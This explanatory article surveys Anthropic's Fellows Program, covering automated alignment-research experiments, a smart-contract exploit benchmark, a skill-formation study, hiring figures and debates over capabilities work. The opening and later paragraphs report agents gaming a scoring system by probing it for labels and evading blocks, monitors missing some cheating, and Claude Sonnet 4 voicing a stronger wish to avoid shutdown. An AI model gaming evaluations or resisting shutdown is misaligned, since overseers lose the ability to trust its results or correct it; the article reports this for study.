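The comparison with people is uneven, because the two authors tuned existing methods for a week while the agents had far more working time and could invent new ones. The agents also cheated in ways none of the authors had predicted. On maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they did not need the teacher. On programming problems, they ran the code they were supposed to judge. They also extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. When the authors blocked some of these tricks, the agents found others.

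The team used the chat data for the main result because it was harder to exploit in these ways. Even there, the agents could submit unlimited attempts and keep the best score, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The methods' results on other data are better evidence. The best method also worked on the maths and programming data, while a second worked only on maths. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the method gained half a point, which could easily be chance. The team suspects it set the method up poorly, but also acknowledges that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they work with.

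In August 2026, a follow-up led by the fellow Chen Yueh-Han, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), moved from this laboratory problem to faults that developers already try to fix. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten of these faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The researchers measured each fault on three to five public benchmarks and scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. A method had to improve on every benchmark to get a combined score above zero. A separate model checked the agents' code before it ran, and the researchers rejected methods that made the models less capable.

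The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). They also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they improved nearly all the results in Petri audits. The researchers paid 28 experienced people to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals. However, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The people also could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, as Chen and colleagues point out.

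Anthropic then tried the approach on one of its own models, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 found a way to close 65% of the gap, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This result is much more encouraging than the earlier attempt with Sonnet 4, but the score covers only the ten faults that the agents set out to fix. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning. Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

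Cheating was rarer this time. A monitor found it in 39 of about 1,600 runs (2.4%), and the researchers excluded those runs. The monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed some cases. Other fellows have tested AI monitors and, according to Anthropic, found blind spots in leading ones.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, which suggests that they may not need expert guidance on problems like these. But these problems came with a score to improve, while much of safety research has no such score and requires judgment instead. Hasan Baig, another fellow, helped build a test of that judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to rate AI-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their ratings. The prompts for these proposals came partly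 from 93 project ideas presented in the Fellows Program. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

The team estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time; guessing would give 50%. Most other models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. So for now, agents are much better at improving a score people have chosen than at judging which research is worth doing.

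### Blockchain exploits and programming skills

Two other projects examined AI's effects on the wider world. In the first, the fellows Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian measured how much money AI agents could steal from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer funds automatically. They and their colleagues collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For the contracts attacked after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together produced simulated exploits worth $4.6 million. In a statement quoted by CyberInsider, Anthropic said that agents had gone from exploiting 2% of the recent contracts to 56% in a year. These contracts all had flaws that someone had already found, so a second test on 2,849 new ones is a better guide to whether such attacks would be profitable. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic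 study shows leading AI models racking up millions*, agents found two previously unknown flaws, and GPT-5 made a simulated $3,694 at a cost of $3,476. That margin is small, but it will grow as models improve or become cheaper. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Mythos Preview beat every other model it tested on an updated version of the benchmark. Developers can use the same kind of agent to check a contract before releasing it, which is important because they generally can't change it afterwards.

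The second project, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026), was a randomised experiment in which developers completed a task with an unfamiliar programming library, with or without AI assistance, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. Engineer's Codex reports that each group had 26 people and that the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is a fairly large effect (0.74 standard deviations), and the gap was widest on debugging questions. The AI group's median time was 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, credits the paper to the Fellows Program and questions whether it proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers concluded. The experiment covered only one short task and a quiz taken soon afterwards, so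 it doesn't prove that, but it does suggest that people who rely on AI while learning a tool may be less able to spot the AI's mistakes later.

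## Where fellows go afterwards and the dispute over the program's purpose

Anthropic has several times published the share of fellows who produced papers and the share it went on to hire. Both numbers have drifted downwards:

| When and where Anthropic published the figures | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26, program page | over 80% of the first cohort produced papers | over 40% of the first cohort joined |
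| January 2026, job description | over 80% in previous cohorts | over 40% received a full-time offer |
| June 2026, reinforcement learning posting | over 80% in one earlier cohort | 25 to 50% received a full-time offer |
| Late 2026, program page | over 65% of all fellows published work | over 35% from past cohorts joined |

Much of the decline may come from how Anthropic counted. Anthropic first reported that over 40% of fellows had joined the company, but in its January job description it gave the same percentage for offers, which a fellow can turn down. Both statements can be true because "over 40%" is only a minimum. The October 2025 cohort was still at work in January, so both figures must come mostly from the pilot, which was planned for only 10 to 15 people. If it took that many, "over 40%" means at least five to seven fellows, and one more hire would have raised the rate by 7 to 10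 percentage points.

By June Anthropic had switched to a range, presumably because the rate differed between cohorts. Built In repeated the range in an article that month and promised readers "a shot at an AI career".

The late-2026 figure for publications covers everyone who has taken part, including people who had just finished or were still working on a project. If, for example, 50 of 200 fellows had not yet had time to publish, the 130 who had published would be 65% of the total but 87% of those with enough time. That would be higher than the pilot's 80%. Anthropic gives no breakdown by cohort, so the real trend could be up or down. Even the pilot fell short of the original goal of a first-author paper for every fellow, though that was a lot to ask of people new to the field.

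Thirty-five percent of 150 to 200 people is roughly 50 to 70 hires. Anthropic says these fellows joined "to work full-time on AI safety", so the figure may exclude anyone it hired for other work.

None of these numbers measure how much the fellowship changed anyone's career, because selection is strict and many fellows could probably have found a safety job anyway. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who were narrowly rejected in the last round. The program would deserve much less credit if half of those applicants were working in safety a year later than if almost none were.

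Constellation reports that over 80% of the first cohort of its Astra Fellowship now work full-time in AI safety. That is twice Anthropic's rate, but the two are hard to compare because Constellation's figure includes jobs at any organisation, among them OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic itself. Anthropic says it has also helped "many more" fellows into safety jobs elsewhere, but gives no number.

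The program matters for Anthropic's own hiring. In August 2025, a week before applications closed for the second cohort, Evan Hubinger wrote on an online forum that the fellowship was probably the company's main recruiting route for safety roles, alongside MATS. He thought applying was very likely the best option for anyone who wanted to do safety research there. He had expected such programs to be useful mainly as training, but the quality of the research had impressed him, especially the work on subliminal learning. Hubinger was encouraging people to apply, so his enthusiasm is unsurprising, but he is also well placed to know which programs his colleagues came from.

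The company's totals don't identify the people who stayed. One career that can be traced is Alwin Peng's. He was first author of the rapid-response paper that preceded the program. A year later he was mentoring fellows on the blockchain project with Nicholas Carlini, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic listed him as a potential mentor for engineering projects.

### The argument over two papers

A reader of Hubinger's post objected that two papers from the pilot were not mainly about AI safety, and advised applicants to make sure they wouldn't end up on such a project.

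One of the two was *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, which is about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Longer reasoning usually helps, but the researchers looked for tasks on which it made the answers worse. In one, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant probability about the variety of apple, and asked how many fruits it had. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more details like this distracted them. The researchers also used logic puzzles and prediction problems with misleading clues. A smaller part of the paper dealt directly with safety. When asked about being shut down, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed a stronger wish to preserve itself the longer it reasoned. The critic accepted that this part was relevant but pointed out that most of the paper was about something else.

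His case against the other paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, was more serious, because he considered it some of the most capability-improving research anyone could do. Developers normally need people to label examples, for instance by marking answers right or wrong. The paper's method lets a model produce its own labels, by searching for the set that gets the highest score:

score = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

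Here xᵢ is a question with a proposed answer, yᵢ is the label the model gives it, and P is the probability the model assigns to that label given all the other labelled examples. The first term is high when the labels make one another easy to predict. The second penalises logical conflicts, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms. The search starts from a few random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

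This can work because a pretrained model already has some notion of a correct answer. Labels that follow that notion form a pattern the model can detect, unlike random labels. Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on the correct ones in tests of mathematics, common misconceptions and helpfulness.

The researchers presented the method as a way to supervise models on tasks that people can't judge. The critic doubted that their tests supported this. *TruthfulQA* checks whether a model avoids common misconceptions, so a model can score higher by knowing more without being more honest. The helpfulness test, *Alpaca*, consists almost entirely of harmless requests, such as designing a sudoku puzzle, so it shows little about whether a model would refuse dangerous ones.

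He also questioned the link to scalable oversight. Oversight is meant to give a powerful model the right values, but bad values can be internally consistent too, so searching for consistency can't identify the right ones. He argued that if every technique that uses AI to help train better AI counted as safety research, recursive self-improvement would count too.

The objection about values is strong, because the method can only bring out ideas that are already prominent in the model. Consistency would not reveal a developer's preference for poems about the sun, or a moral principle the model has barely learned. But the critic's standard is demanding. Finding out what a model knows when no person can check the answer is part of the oversight problem, even if it leaves the question of values open. The paper is best described as useful for both safety and capabilities, and it advertises the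 method as a way to improve the training of leading models.

Another participant didn't dispute the classification but defended the program. He estimated that about one project in six had ended up mainly outside safety and another one in six served both safety and other purposes. He thought this was a good ratio, because a few successes account for most of the value of research and projects often turn into something unplanned. The inverse scaling work continued a years-long effort that had begun at FAR AI, a safety research organisation. He argued that if its fellows had kept quiet about an interesting finding because it wasn't about safety, they would have finished the program with nothing to show for it and left the safety results in the same paper unpublished.

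He added that the world invests about 30 times as much in capabilities as in safety, so a little spillover makes no great difference. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of speeding up AI, at least for an average paper, but a weaker one to the complaint about the program's focus, because the scarcer safety research is, the more is lost when a safety fellow works on something else.

The critic replied that applicants should at least know the odds in advance. Fellows choose a project only after accepting a place, so someone who had left a job to work on safety might then face an awkward decision about whether to refuse a project. Another reader who was considering the program was leaning towards the view that all his own ideas for short-term safety research would do more harm than good by making models more capable.

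### Safetywashing

The exchange became heated when the critic called the two papers "safetywashing", a term modeled on greenwashing, which means making a business look more environmentally friendly than it is. He later said he wasn't accusing the researchers of doing it on purpose.

The program's defender considered two definitions of safetywashing. Under the first, companies promote safety for publicity and produce little research that would reduce the danger. He thought this plainly didn't fit, since at least four of the six projects he was counting were aimed at safety and the mentors cared about it. The second comes from a 2024 paper by Dan Hendrycks and others, who applied the term to safety benchmarks on which models improve simply by becoming more capable. The defender conceded that *TruthfulQA* was one of these, which supports the critic's complaint about that test, but he didn't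 think using it made a whole paper safetywashing.

Much of the disagreement was about motives. One participant, who knew several of the authors, considered the word a personal attack on people who sincerely wanted to reduce the risks from AI. He thought that if their work was misguided, the simplest explanation was that they were wrong. He added that if people at Anthropic were deliberately passing off other work as safety research, he would have expected some of them to resign and say so, and as far as he knew nobody had.

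His main opponent compared Anthropic to a tobacco company with a department for cigarette safety. Nobody would trust that department's findings, he argued, even if its statisticians were honest, because an employer's interests can shape research unintentionally. He wanted the term to cover safety research whose mistakes consistently favour the company's income or reputation. He also gave little weight to the lack of public complaints, saying that some people who had worked closely with Anthropic held this view but had signed non-disclosure agreements. The company has said it doesn't plan to enforce those agreements.

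The tobacco comparison is a good reason to check Anthropic's research carefully, but it can't show that any particular paper is biased. On the broader definition, the evidence would have to come from a pattern across many projects, including which questions the mentors propose and whether fellows publish results that embarrass the company. The record on publishing such results is fairly good, since the blackmail study and its follow-up both reflected badly on Claude models. They don't entirely settle the matter, though, because evidence that AI is dangerous also supports Anthropic's case that the world needs a safety-minded developer. The choice of questions is harder to judge from outside, since mentors pitch their ideas in private and only the finished projects become public.

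### Capabilities work in the program

In 2026 Anthropic openly added some capabilities research to the program. Its January posting was still for safety fellows, with a partner program in security. By spring, according to a posting carried by The Rundown AI, Anthropic was expanding the fellowship "across teams at Anthropic" because of its success, and there were five tracks: safety, security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. By September the economics track had become the Anthropic Institute Fellows, according to a USC Viterbi listing.

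Anthropic also changed its description of the program. In January, the stated purpose was to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent", and Anthropic wanted people motivated by reducing catastrophic risks. In the reinforcement learning posting, the stated aim was instead to "foster AI research and engineering talent". The ideal candidate now wanted AI to be safe and beneficial and hoped to move into "empirical AI research", a phrase that had previously included the word "safety".

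Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error on scored tasks, which developers call environments. An environment might be a programming problem with tests that check the solution. One project Anthropic proposed was building environments that make Claude better at something in the fellow's own field. A fellow who did this well would directly improve a commercial product. Other suggestions included better training data, new learning algorithms and environments for safety-related tasks. None of the seven potential mentors had been on the January safety list.

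The systems track is harder to classify. Its fellows might write software that simulates specialised AI chips, but they might also build infrastructure for other fellows' experiments, including those on safety.

Anthropic has also begun to run the capabilities projects separately. In June it considered every applicant for all tracks by default, but in autumn it advertised the systems and reinforcement learning tracks together in a separate posting. A copy of that posting on the job board WFH.team, *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, does not mention Constellation and places the shared workspace in San Francisco instead of Berkeley and London.

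This addresses one of the complaints from 2025, that Anthropic was disguising capabilities work as safety research. Applicants can now see which tracks involve capabilities, and Anthropic uses that word itself. But the complaint about priorities has become stronger. Anthropic founded the program on the argument that safety needed more people, and it now uses the same model of stipends, mentors and possible jobs to attract engineers who will make Claude more capable. Anthropic doesn't report how many fellows each track takes, so it's unclear how far the balance has shifted. The two capabilities tracks, out of five, could account for a handful of people or a large share of the cohort.

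### Whether to work at a frontier lab

Some critics care more about which company people work for than which projects they work on. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the companies that build the most advanced models. Fellows are not staff, but more than a third of past fellows have taken jobs at one of these companies. Anthropic presents those hires as a success, but anyone who agrees with Bengio would have to count them as a drawback of the program.

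When Anthropic's stress-testing team asked the public what the company should do differently, one respondent replied that it might be harming the field by hiring so many of the best safety researchers. He didn't think the researchers were doing anything wrong individually, but he argued that a workplace influences what people notice and take for granted, even when they try to stay independent, and that many of those outside Anthropic already had views similar to the company's. He suggested that Anthropic fund independent research and make its models easier to study. The fellowship partly does this by paying for outside work on public tools, but Anthropic later hires many of the fellows.

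The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved in the direction Bengio warns against. At Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, he led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, sums up his team's hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" and considers that focus prescient. He still joined Anthropic, to help design Claude's character and constitution. He showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, but stressed that he spoke only for himself.

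His new job is a good example of work that can only be done inside Anthropic. Outsiders can criticise Claude's constitution, but someone at the company has to write it, and the fellows' work on midtraining suggests that how a developer explains its principles can change how a model behaves. Some of the fellows' research has also needed Anthropic's help, since only the company could try the automated researchers' method on an unreleased Claude model.

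But good safety staff also make a company's products more reliable and its assurances more believable, which helps it compete and perhaps build dangerous systems sooner. Which effect is larger depends on the job. Someone who changes how Claude is trained to treat people has a stronger case for staying than someone whose work mostly improves sales, and the same reasoning applies to a fellow with an offer from Anthropic.

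### Two newer programs

Anthropic has since adapted the fellowship for people who are further along in their careers or work in other fields. Crawford (2026) told legal academics about one of these programs, the Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship, in *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic* in mid-October. Applicants need a doctorate or similar research experience, and the program runs from January 12 to May 8, 2027.

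Its purpose, Anthropic says, is to "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities" in the fellows' own fields. A philosopher might write hard cases in ethics, and an economist might set modelling problems with known answers. Some of this material will become reinforcement learning environments, so the work is partly capabilities research on questions where experts rely on judgment. Anthropic reasons that AI could become a real partner on such questions, including those in AI safety, if people who know the subjects well help develop it.

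The Anthropic Residency is closer to the original idea of helping people move into AI safety. Residents need no background in machine learning. They can stay for six weeks, three months or six months, and their time includes self-study, talks and research with a mentor. Anthropic took applications until November 22, 2026. The potential mentors include Hubinger, Ethan Perez, Sara Price and Samuel Marks, all of whom have worked with fellows.

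According to Anthropic, the Fellows Program showed how quickly newcomers can contribute. The company now wants senior people because, as models improve, research depends more on framing an agenda and judging "what is worth doing". That fits the results of *TASTE*, the fellows' test of research judgment, on which the best model did only modestly better than guessing. Anthropic hopes every resident will be able to continue in AI research full-time, there or elsewhere. Most of its research jobs require a move to San Francisco.
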